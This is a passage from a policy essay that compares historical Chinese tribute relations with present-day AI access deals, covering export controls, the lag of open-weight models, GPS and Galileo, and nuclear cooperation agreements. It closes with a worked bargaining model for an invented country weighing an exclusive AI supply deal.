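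Hedging between powers can also end quickly. Goryeo's room to hedge depended on having two strong courts to deal with, and it shrank when the Jurchens destroyed the Liao in 1125. The next year Goryeo acknowledged the new Jin emperor as its superior. Kazakhstan's freedom similarly depends on China offering a worthwhile alternative. The closer Chinese chips and models come to American ones, the more of Washington's terms Kazakhstan can refuse.

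Closer allies hedge as well. McGregor quotes a commentator in Seoul who said that the leaders bending the knee to Trump are, in their heads, "preparing for a world without the US". In AI, the European Union asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos while trying to depend less on American models.

A general theory of how small states deal with large ones would predict much of this without Chinese history. Kazakhstan, for example, has balanced Russia, China and the West since the 1990s. The history adds detail about where to look for differences between what a state formally accepts and what it does. The comparison holds for partial acceptance, which is the most useful of the five points to a negotiator.

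## Gifts, payment and dependence: what matches and what does not

Vassals that were only partly loyal to the emperor often still profited from him. The early Ming court gave most of its sea-trading vassals more than they brought, so if one stopped coming, the court lost some prestige but kept the silk it would have given in return.

### Who pays

In AI access deals the weaker side usually pays. It buys the chips or subscriptions, and may also invest in the supplier's country or offer minerals. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the Emirates have put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) describes how the Gulf deals of May 2025 combined chips with investment, security guarantees and political alignment, and compares them to the arms diplomacy of the mid-twentieth century. Arms diplomacy is a closer match than the Ming court,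 because arms buyers often both paid the seller and aligned with it politically.

Some states in East Asia paid more than they received. Korea lost money on its relationship with China, and the Song sent the Liao silver and silk every year. Both were paying for safety, which they could not resell, whereas a Gulf company can rent out its Nvidia processors and may well earn more than it paid.

The direction of payment affects who can credibly threaten to cut the other off. The Ming could save money by suspending a vassal's missions, and in 1793 the Qianlong emperor told George III that China had no need of British manufactures. An AI supplier that cuts off a partner loses a customer. In the speculative essay *The Compute Bloc*, Gretzinger argues that market size is the only leverage a state can have without making chips. Chips and models cost so much to develop that companies need large markets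 to recover the money. The essay's main example is the European Union, which has hundreds of millions of consumers and very little frontier computing of its own.

The June 2026 order exposed a weakness in this argument. The Commerce Department stopped the supply, and Anthropic lost sales as a result. European customers could have hurt Anthropic by leaving, but that would have done little harm to the department. Their leverage over the US government therefore depends on how well American companies can lobby it.

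### Free models and cheap access

A few AI offers look more like the emperor's gifts.

| Offer | Who bears the cost | What the giver wants | Closest tribute practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export packages | The buyer, with help from American loans and guarantees | Lasting customers who do not buy Chinese | Licensed trade |
| Free or cheap accounts for schools | The developer | Future users and an endorsement | Gifts to envoys |
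| Chinese open-weight models | The developer | Users, and paying customers for hosted versions | None, because the giver does not choose the recipients |
| Easier Chinese export licences for WAICO members | The Chinese state, which gives up some control | Members for its organisation | Trade permits for states that sent tribute |

The school accounts resemble the old gifts in that every extra pupil uses computing time, as every extra envoy used food and lodging. A developer that gives accounts away will therefore eventually ration them. But companies have long handed out samples to win customers, and the history of tribute adds little to our understanding of that practice.

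Open-weight models work differently. Moonshot spends practically nothing when one more ministry downloads Kimi K3, so it has no reason to ration downloads. The gift cannot reward a friend, because an American agency can download the same file as Kazakhstan, and neither has to acknowledge anything in return. China may gain goodwill and some influence over how other countries build their systems, but Ming officials expected people to come to court to receive gifts.

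The fourth and newest offer is the closest to tribute. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. A commerce ministry spokesman told the state news agency Xinhua that exports needed for training, sharing technology and writing rules among members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in July, would get more convenient treatment. The early Ming likewise reserved legal trade for states that sent tribute. The 2026 proposal is much milder, because outsiders can still apply for licences and the ministry expects most AI technology to remain free to export. Still, WAICO membership could soon bring a commercial privilege, which it had hardly done before.

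### How much depended on the trade

Ryukyu's economy depended largely on trade with China, while losing the emperor's goodwill would have hurt Korea more than losing his silk. Neither government needed Chinese goods for its daily work. A Ryukyuan magistrate, for example, could go on hearing cases if his supply of silk stopped.

Models can become part of an organization's daily work. Banks use AI to detect fraud, and large companies use frontier models to write software and guard their networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* records that when Anthropic shut down Fable 5, businesses that had built it into their production systems were interrupted mid-task. Ereli argues more broadly that security, production, finance and knowledge all increasingly depend on compute. The British scholar Susan Strange identified these four as the sources of structural power, the ability to set the framework within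 which others must act.

Ereli describes a trend more than the present situation. Most successful cyber intrusions still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so even losing the best model for cyber defence is mainly a future danger. A state that signs a deal in 2026 could probably run its hospitals without foreign models. By the end of a ten-year agreement it might not be able to, and it would still be bound by terms it accepted when it depended less on those models.

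### Cutting off and watching

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a theory of this kind of dependence, which they called "weaponised interdependence". Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because people gain most by joining the network that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, is an example of both. After September 2001 the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

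Reddy, in an essay on concentrated power, finds the same two effects in Britain's undersea telegraph cables. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables, which pushed German messages onto routes where Britain could read or block them. The advantage faded as radio improved and other countries laid their own cables.

Chinese courts sometimes tried to use trade as leverage. In 1785, in a quarrel over banditry, the Qing closed the border market at Kyakhta, where Russia bought tea and rhubarb. They reopened it in 1792 after Russia accepted terms on punishing offenders. Russia was more a treaty partner than a vassal, but the case shows that closing a market could work. The tactic also encouraged overconfidence. In 1839 Commissioner Lin Zexu drafted a letter to Queen Victoria suggesting that foreigners could not live without Chinese tea and rhubarb. Britain went to war anyway,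 and later grew its own tea in India.

Even a successful closure stopped only new goods. A king whose mission the Ming refused kept the silk and porcelain he already had, and his merchants could often find another route, as Japanese merchants did after Japan stopped sending tribute.

The Chinese courts were even less able to monitor their tributaries than to cut them off. Before the 1880s the Qing kept no resident official in Seoul, and Ryukyu's kings had to hide the Japanese presence from Chinese envoys for only a few months in each reign.

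A supplier of a hosted frontier model can do both inside another country's ministries. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and believed the Chinese state was sponsoring it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the company could estimate that the model was doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It could do this because the attackers were working through its service. A foreign government's questions also pass through the supplier's service. A contract can forbid the supplier to store them, but the customer would struggle to check that it complied.

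Ereli writes that every query passes through a handful of hands. This is true of hosted models but not of all AI, because a ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own machines sends the developer nothing. The remaining hub for those machines is the chip supply, where Washington can refuse new shipments and require inspections of chips already delivered.

The withdrawal of June 2026 therefore has no good precedent in the tribute system. *Sovereign by necessity?* contrasts the June order, which restricted a running service, with Cold War export controls, which restricted machines and blueprints. Buyers could keep using a machine after relations soured, but Fable's users lost access within hours, wherever they were.

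### GPS and Galileo

Allies have reacted before to a service that one government could withdraw. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals anyone may use for free. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so receivers could be off by up to about 100 metres. After that it could still deny the service in a crisis.

The European Union decided in 2002 to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although American officials had lobbied against it. Galileo began service in December 2016. Russia revived its GLONASS satellites and China built BeiDou, and *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the combined cost of the three at tens of billions of dollars. The United States had never cut off its European allies from GPS, but the possibility was enough to make them build Galileo, because no assurance from Washington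 could bind a later president.

The Russian and Chinese systems are weak evidence, since no rival would want to navigate by American military satellites. Galileo is a better test, but European governments built it only partly because they feared being denied access to GPS. They also wanted contracts for their own space industry and a system under civilian control. Japan, an equally close ally, chose at first to supplement GPS with a few satellites of its own. The case supports the modest prediction that some allies will pay a great deal for a second source, even while relations are good.

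Galileo also created a new gatekeeper, the EU. Britain helped pay for the system but lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU. The British government announced its own system in 2018 and dropped the plan two years later. A middle power that joins a European AI project should expect someone to control access there as well.

AI dependence is harder to escape than GPS dependence for two reasons. A GPS receiver sends nothing back, so the United States can deny the signal but cannot use it to see who is navigating where, whereas the provider of a hosted model receives everything the user asks. Satellite navigation also improved slowly enough for Europe to spend fourteen years catching up, but a state that took fourteen years to match the frontier models of 2026 would end up with an obsolete model. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that no state outside the United States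 and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. It cites an index in which about 70 percent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Most allies that want a second source will therefore need to find a model they can download.

### Open-weight models as the way out

In December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

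| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag does not shrink steadily towards zero in these figures. It also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. That day, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon Ergo scored 323.

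The result is encouraging for the allies who lost Fable 5 in June, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 had. Even if Washington had never lifted the June order, a government would have waited less than five months for a better-scoring model that nobody could take away.

Cyber defence is a worse case. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of hacking and security tasks kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the finding in *The Epoch Brief* in October. A lag of half a year matters little to a tax office, but it matters a good deal to a network defender whose attackers may have found a way to misuse the newest closed model.

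The outside option also depends on two governments, and the best open models are Chinese. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, gave the first clear warning in July. It reported that China's commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

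The October proposal turned out more generous. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports its thresholds from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. They cover models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, have more than two trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten for ability. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be covered. But Xinhua reports that companies releasing models openly would get nearly automatic licences, and that the rules would not apply to technology already in the public domain. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed an interim registration within a week. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out during the ministries' comment period, which closed on 15 November. The ministries appear not to have issued a final list by early December.

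Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model in a foreign customer's own data centre, because the installation would count as an export of technology. The customer could use the same model over the internet without a Chinese licence. The licence requirement would therefore apply to the copy that a government relying on Chinese models could keep if it lost the online service. Open releases would also need licences, which the ministry would grant automatically, but it could later stop doing so without changing the list.

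*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that when Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, two groups of companies objected within days of each other. An association of start-ups wanted rules based on a model's abilities and uses, not on whether its weights were public. A coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the open models, lobbied for limits. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

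An ally that fears American displeasure can use Amazon Ergo instead. By Raschka's measure, Ergo lags about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which already lags by three. The extra lag is tolerable for most purposes, and this option did not exist until 1 December.

### Pace

Ryukyu's two-yearly schedule lasted, with interruptions, from the 1470s to the 1870s, and the seal that the Qing gave its king in 1654 served his successors for over two centuries. The American chip tiers lasted four months. Politics explains some of the difference, but the goods are also changing quickly. On Raschka's index, Fable 5 scored between 323 and 337 in June, and the leader in December scored 368. The leading companies change places as well. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon drew level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5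 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

Because AI models improve quickly, a supplier can do lasting damage with a short interruption. A state that loses frontier models for a year comes back to several new generations that its staff have not learned to use. By contrast, a vassal that the Ming let back in after ten years found much the same silk at Ningbo.

It also makes promises about particular models nearly worthless. A government that won guaranteed access to Fable 5 in June would, by November, have held the right to pay for a model weaker than one it could download for free. Chips age too, though less simply. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. On that estimate, a data centre that needed 8,000 chips for some task would need only 1,000 of them two years later. The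 partner's chips would keep becoming more useful, but the partner would fall behind anyone who was still buying more.

Zhou's game assumes that payoffs stay fixed while each side learns what the other will do. China and Korea had generations to learn this. In an AI deal, the value of complying may change before either side has seen how the other reacts to a breach, so stable habits of give and take are less likely to form.

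### Are models becoming interchangeable?

A state loses very little by losing its supplier if another model will do as well. The evidence that models are interchangeable is fairly strong for ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's interface for software developers at the end of March. Mozilla found in September that the best open model trailed the leading closed one by three points on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price.

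A state that can replace one model with another may still need months to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry gets 100 units of value a month from a frontier model and would get 90 from an open one, but needs six months to move its systems. If access stops, it loses 600 units during the move and 10 a month afterwards, a total of 660 over the year. If it has already tested the open model and can move in one month, it loses 210. If the two models were equal but the ministry had not prepared, it would still lose 600. The calculation overstates the harm where older models remain available, as Anthropic's did in June. Even so, the time needed to switch probably matters more than the difference in quality.

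The choice of supplier is also narrower than it looks. A company that can switch freely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can withstand a dispute with any one of them, but its access still depends on American law. The same is true of a customer that uses Kimi K3 through Fireworks, an American host. Most users of the largest open models rely on hosts like Fireworks.

*Sovereign by necessity?* answers the related objection that controls on software always fail eventually. American limits on encryption exports collapsed by 2000 because anyone could copy the code. Controls on models may also fail, but a state could go several years without access before they do.

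If AI models were interchangeable, leverage would come from control of the chips instead. Ereli cites an estimate that Nvidia had 88 percent of the market for AI processors, and TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Huawei offers a Chinese alternative, though Ereli expects China to remain constrained in the most advanced chips for some years. Kazakhstan could switch models at Ekibastuz within months, but it would still need an American licence for the Nvidia processors to run either model.

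## Using the model to draft or judge an access deal: a worked example

A government that depends on foreign processors, as Kazakhstan does, can still bargain over what it gives in return and what happens if the supply stops. Talmark is an invented country, and every detail and figure below is illustrative. An American developer offers Talmark's ministries and hospitals its best models for ten years. The models would run on Nvidia processors in a new data centre that an American cloud company would build in Talmark. Talmark would pay for the service, provide a site with a quick grid connection, and sign a declaration calling the United States its trusted partner in AI. A later draft adds that Talmark may not join China's AI organisation or use Chinese models in government.

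### Six steps

1. Name who grants the supply and who can overrule the grant. Talmark's contract is with the developer, but the cloud company runs the machines, the Commerce Department licenses the processors, and the White House has been deciding who may have new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for releasing models, so it was unclear whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Talmark needs a commitment from each party that could stop the supply, or at least a written record of which ones have refused to give one.

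2. List what each side must acknowledge in public. Talmark's list has one declaration on it, and the opposition at home and officials in Beijing will both read it. The American side should have a list too. If Talmark calls the United States a trusted partner, it can ask what the same label entitles Talmark to.

3. Price what flows each way, per year, including the things nobody has sent a bill for. Talmark's quick grid connection is one of these. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They estimate that a year's delay costs an American one about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They put the typical time from approval to running chips at 22 months in the Emirates and 42 in Germany. A country that can save a company a year is offering something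 valuable and should not give it away as a courtesy.

4. Find the exclusivity clause, which may be outside the main text. The nuclear agreement that Saudi Arabia and the United States signed in July 2026 commits the kingdom to "qualified suppliers", and these can include foreign firms if both governments agree. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), two confidential letters accompany it, and one reportedly says more about favouring American suppliers. Talmark should ask for a clause stating that the published text is the whole agreement.

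5. Find the exit. Talmark needs to know how much notice it would get, whether the other side can suspend service before the notice runs out, and who keeps the data, the processors and any stored copy of a model.

6. Only then ask which historical inference applies, if any. Name the outcome, the vassal and the period, and check that the cause is present in Talmark's case too. Early Ming generosity tells Talmark nothing, because Talmark is paying. Goryeo's bargaining between the Song and the Liao is relevant if Beijing also wants Talmark, since Talmark can then refuse one clause without losing every supplier. If no inference passes, the memo should leave the history out.

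An American negotiator can use the same steps. In the fourth, he would ask which promises he could check from Washington and which would need inspectors.

### The most that Talmark should give

Suppose frontier access is worth V = 100 a year to Talmark after fees. If Talmark refuses the deal, it can run an open model on its own machines, which gives it a share q of that value, or qV. If it accepts, access survives the year with probability p. A cut-off ends the service and causes a further loss of L = 50 from interrupted work.

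If it signs and keeps the open model ready, it gets V when access survives. When access fails, it falls back on qV and pays L. On average it gets pV + (1−p)(qV − L). Subtracting the qV that it would have had anyway leaves

p(1−q)V − (1−p)L.

Before counting its other terms, the deal gives Talmark the improvement over its open model whenever access survives, minus the average loss from disruption. If the other terms take more than that from Talmark, refusing is better.

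If exclusivity makes Talmark give up the open model, it has nothing to fall back on. It gets pV − (1−p)L on average and has given up qV for certain, so the limit is

pV − (1−p)L − qV.

This limit is lower by (1−p)qV, the value of the fallback multiplied by the chance of needing it.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the expected gain from the improvement is 0.9 × 40 = 36 and the expected loss from disruption is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so Talmark can accept terms that make it lose up to 31. Without the fallback, the limit is 90 − 5 − 60 = 25. Suppose the public declaration makes Talmark lose 5 a year through criticism at home and cooler relations with Beijing, and the declaration and exclusivity together make it lose 20.

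| Chance access survives (p) | Share from the outside option (q) | Limit if Talmark keeps it | Limit if Talmark loses it | Recognition alone, cost 5 | Recognition and exclusivity, cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 31 | 25 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 13 | 5 | Accept | Refuse |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 13 | −5 | Accept | Refuse |

Talmark accepts recognition alone in all three cases. It accepts exclusivity only when access is reliable and Talmark's alternative is fairly poor, and even then it gains only 5, compared with 26 from recognition alone. When p is 0.7, Talmark would lose from exclusivity even if nobody there or in Beijing objected to it.

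The supplier can use the same arithmetic to work out how reliable access must be for Talmark to accept exclusivity. When the open model is worth 60, Talmark accepts the clause only if access has at least a 0.87 probability of surviving. When the open model is worth 80, access would have to be certain, and Talmark would then only break even. As open models improve, American negotiators will find it harder to secure exclusivity by promising reliability alone.

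### Signing and hedging quietly

Talmark could also sign the exclusive deal and secretly keep a Chinese model running. Suppose this halves the cost of the public terms, from 20 to 10, because Beijing knows the break is not real. Let d be the chance that the Americans find out and end the supply. Access now survives with probability p(1−d), and Talmark still has its fallback, so the limit for a state that keeps its alternative applies with p(1−d) in place of p.

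In the first case in the table, Talmark does better by cheating than by complying if d is below about 20 percent. In the other two, where Talmark would otherwise refuse, it gains from signing and cheating only if d is below about 5 percent. The supplier therefore has more reason to inspect the partner that gains most from the deal, since that partner will cheat at a higher risk of detection. If cheating does not reduce the public cost, the first threshold falls to about 7 percent, and Talmark never signs in the other two cases. Fear of detection has the same effect here as fear of an expedition in Zhou's game.

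### What the model leaves out

The calculation covers one year and assumes that a cut-off lasts the whole year. Fable's users lost access for less than three weeks in June 2026, so most of their loss was disruption. The model also holds q fixed, although a deal may run for ten years. If a better open model raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 in the third year, Talmark will be bound by a clause it would no longer accept. It should therefore ask for a short exclusivity term or a date on which either side can reopen the clause.

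Averages also hide the worst outcome. If Talmark signs the exclusive deal and then loses access, it ends the year at −70, which is 130 worse than refusing. If it signs only the declaration, keeps its open model and then loses access, it ends at 5. A cautious government might therefore reject exclusivity in every case. Cut-offs are also more likely in a crisis, when hospitals and network defenders would need the models most, so L is probably higher then.

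An exclusive deal can still leave Talmark part of its alternative. Suppose the clause bans Chinese models but lets Talmark keep an American open one, such as Amazon Ergo, worth 50. The limits for the exclusive deal become 30, 10 and 10, and Talmark still accepts a cost of 20 only in the first case. Washington gives up almost nothing by allowing this exemption, and the deal becomes considerably better for Talmark, particularly when access is unreliable.

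The model leaves out the supplier's payoffs and any rival bid. Beijing could offer Talmark something to stay out of the exclusive deal, which would make refusing more valuable. Talmark's neighbours may also sign, and its firms may then lose business to theirs.

### What the weaker side can do

Talmark can improve its bargaining position by preparing for a cut-off before it negotiates. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different producer governments, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Governments should store the weights themselves, have enough machines in the country to run them, and regularly practise switching to the fallback. The paper estimates that adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, and a team able to test foreign models costs tens of millions a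 year.

Practice reduces L. If L falls from 50 to 10, Talmark's limits in the third case rise from 13 and −5 to 25 and 7. A better open model raises q, which lowers the limits because Talmark needs the deal less. Talmark is still better off, since it can refuse more and has more if it refuses.

Having suppliers under two producer governments means buying from both American and Chinese firms, which the exclusivity clause forbids. The American government gives its own agencies similar advice. In a national security memorandum of June 2026, which *Sovereign by necessity?* cites, it tells them to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems. Talmark's negotiators could quote the memorandum in the talks.

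Supply can also fail without a cut-off. The developer may raise prices once ministries have built their work around its model. It may ration service when chips are short, because every answer uses computing time that it could sell elsewhere. Talmark can guard against price rises by making sure its software works with several models. Rationing is harder to prevent, because nobody can stockpile answers, but the contract can reserve a stated amount of capacity. A national agreement can extend such terms to hospitals and small firms, which would otherwise have to accept the developer's standard conditions. The agreement should promise access to the best model on sale to American companies, on the same terms, because a named model will soon be out of date.

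A plan for middle powers from the research group Forethought is more ambitious. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that other countries could then fall hopelessly behind. It recommends that middle powers use their leverage while the United States still needs their help against China. Its proposals include hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, investing in the developers, supporting American foreign policy, and using the models so widely that cutting off access would hurt the developers.

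Widespread use also makes a cut-off more harmful to the user. If wide use doubled L to 100, Talmark's limit in the third case would fall from 13 to −2 even with its open model in reserve, so it would refuse the declaration too. Wide use helps only if it makes access noticeably more reliable, and in June Anthropic's losses did not stop the Commerce Department. Hosting is more likely to make access reliable, because the supplier has a building and expensive machines in the country.

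Forethought also argues that middle powers need to be able to credibly threaten to turn to China, including by selling it chips and chip-making equipment. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could make that threat, though at great risk to their security. Talmark makes neither chips nor the equipment. For a later stage, Forethought suggests that allies should be able to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise, which is hard to imagine in any negotiation soon. Its last resort is superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries. Forethought concedes that this would bind the United States only if it permanently handed over political and military power to AI, and that other states would struggle to verify it.

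Joining with others is more practical for a small state. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors want democracies to approve each other's data-centre investments quickly, jointly develop critical mineral supplies and share safety research. China's vassals never formed such a league, and France and Japan took them one at a time. But the proposed coalition includes the United States, so it would give Talmark more partners without protecting it from a letter from the Commerce Department. For that protection, it would need an agreement among the buyers.

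### What the stronger side can offer

Reliability matters most to a partner that has given up its alternative. When q is 0.6, raising p by ten percentage points adds 9 to Talmark's limit if it keeps its open model and 15 if it does not. An American negotiator who wants exclusivity should therefore expect to offer assurances in return.

Besides published criteria, *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that developers who suspend general access keep serving allied countries' cyber security agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an American agency with legal powers to review the security of frontier models. Its emergency remedies would be proportionate to the danger, so that a flaw in one safeguard need not shut a model down worldwide. The agency could eventually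 recognise allies' reviews.

The usual objection is that the companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is worse, because in June the government acted on one company's claims about another's model without any standard way to test them. He is probably right about that. His agency would make decisions more predictable, but it would not give Talmark any right to supply.

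Notice periods are harder for a supplier to grant. If a model can help attackers break into networks, thirty days' notice gives them thirty more days to use it. A reasonable compromise would require notice for restrictions made for policy reasons, such as a dispute over trade or China, and allow immediate suspension when the government has evidence of a specific danger. Named hospitals could keep a limited service in either case. If notice cut L from 50 to 10 but p stayed at 0.7, Talmark's limit for exclusivity would be 7 and it would still refuse, so the supplier also has to make a cut-off less likely.

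### Civil nuclear agreements as a template

Civil nuclear agreements already cover the supply of a dangerous technology by a powerful state to a dependent buyer, and they set out the conditions in writing. In a patent of investiture, the emperor told a king to be loyal and keep order, but the patent listed no grounds for suspending the king's tribute missions and made no provision for inspectors.

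Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States must have a framework agreement with the buyer's government before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a guide for Congress, explains the nine conditions that an agreement with a state without nuclear weapons must normally meet. The buyer must accept permanent safeguards on what it receives and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material. It may not use the goods for weapons, pass them on without American consent, or enrich or reprocess the material without approval. The United States can demand the goods back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

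Congress has 90 days to review an ordinary agreement, which then takes effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. The law also lists events that require exports to stop, such as a nuclear test or a serious breach of safeguards. The president can waive that requirement, but Congress can object. Most agreements last thirty years. Kazakhstan's runs until November 2029 and has no renewal terms, so a successor would have to go through Congress.

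| Nuclear provision | Possible clause in an AI access deal |
|---|---|
| Conditions follow the material wherever it goes | Limits on reselling processors, or time on them, to barred users |
| IAEA inspection | Inspection of the data centre by a body that both sides accept |
| Listed grounds for stopping exports | Listed grounds for suspending a model, with reasons in writing |
| Long-term advance consent, as Japan has for reprocessing | Approval in advance for classes of users, such as hospitals |
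| India's fuel reserve | Stored open weights and the machines to run them |

Inspection has limits. The safeguards in the new Saudi agreement let the IAEA visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, objects that these visits cover only sites of American-Saudi cooperation. An inspector at Talmark's American-built data centre would likewise learn nothing about a Chinese model in the interior ministry. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, so the inspectors might have to come from the supplier, which Talmark would have less reason to trust.

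A written agreement does not guarantee supply either. Kerr and Nikitin point out that a section 123 agreement permits cooperation but does not promise it. For example, the United States agreed in 1963 to fuel two reactors at Tarapur in India, but stopped after India's 1974 nuclear test. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) describes the plant as "left high and dry". France took over the supply in the 1980s.

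India then bargained for protection against another cut-off. In its later agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2007), the United States promised to help India negotiate a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA and to support an Indian reserve of fuel. If supplies stopped anyway, the two governments would call together other suppliers, such as Russia and France, to restore them. Talmark could ask for similar protection in the form of stored weights and a named substitute supplier.

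The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* explains that either side can end the U.S.-India agreement with one year's written notice. A critical commentary, *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (2007), points out that the United States can suspend cooperation immediately during that year and does not have to arrange another supply. A notice period is therefore of little use to Talmark unless service continues until it ends.

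A president can also add conditions after signing. The day after announcing the Saudi agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the Saudis did not respond. In early December, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect within the month, though White House officials still insisted on the condition (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The written text did not stop Trump from adding a demand, but it lets the Saudis show that they never agreed to that demand.

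Terms also vary between partners. The Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009, while India, Japan and the European nuclear community have American consent for some of the same activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*. The Emirati agreement therefore promises terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. Talmark should copy that clause, since its neighbours may get a better offer next year.

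The most important difference is how quickly a cutoff takes effect. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which gives a buyer time to find another supplier, but a hosted model stops working as soon as access is cut off. Nuclear agreements also take years to negotiate. A government that cannot wait could begin with something like the non-binding nuclear memoranda that The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes, which prepare a country for a full agreement. Most AI declarations and memoranda are still at that stage, and Talmark should not rely on one for its hospitals' systems.

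### Common errors

A quick way to test a memo that uses the tribute analogy is to delete the history. If the recommendation and its reasons are unchanged, the argument didn't need the history. If the recommendation no longer follows, the inference from the history to the recommendation has to pass the sixth step.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating the word as a verdict | A minister rejects the deal as vassalage but cannot name the clause he would remove |
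| Merging the dynasties | "For two thousand years" introduces a claim that holds only for the early Ming |
| Taking ceremony for compliance | The supplier cites the signing as evidence that Chinese equipment has gone |
| Looking for a single emperor | The memo refers to "the Americans" and never separates the developer from the Commerce Department |
| Forgetting the rival court | The only options are to sign or refuse, with no estimate of what Beijing or an open model would provide |
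| Expecting gifts | The budget assumes that low introductory prices will last, though the contract does not promise it |
| Assuming that leaving is cheap | The memo has no figure for the cost of a cut-off and no date for the last test of the fallback |

The last error is the most expensive for Talmark. If it sets L at zero when p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, it will think it can accept terms costing up to 28 while keeping its open model. The true limit is 13, so a deal whose terms cost 25 would look like a gain of 3 a year but lose it 12.
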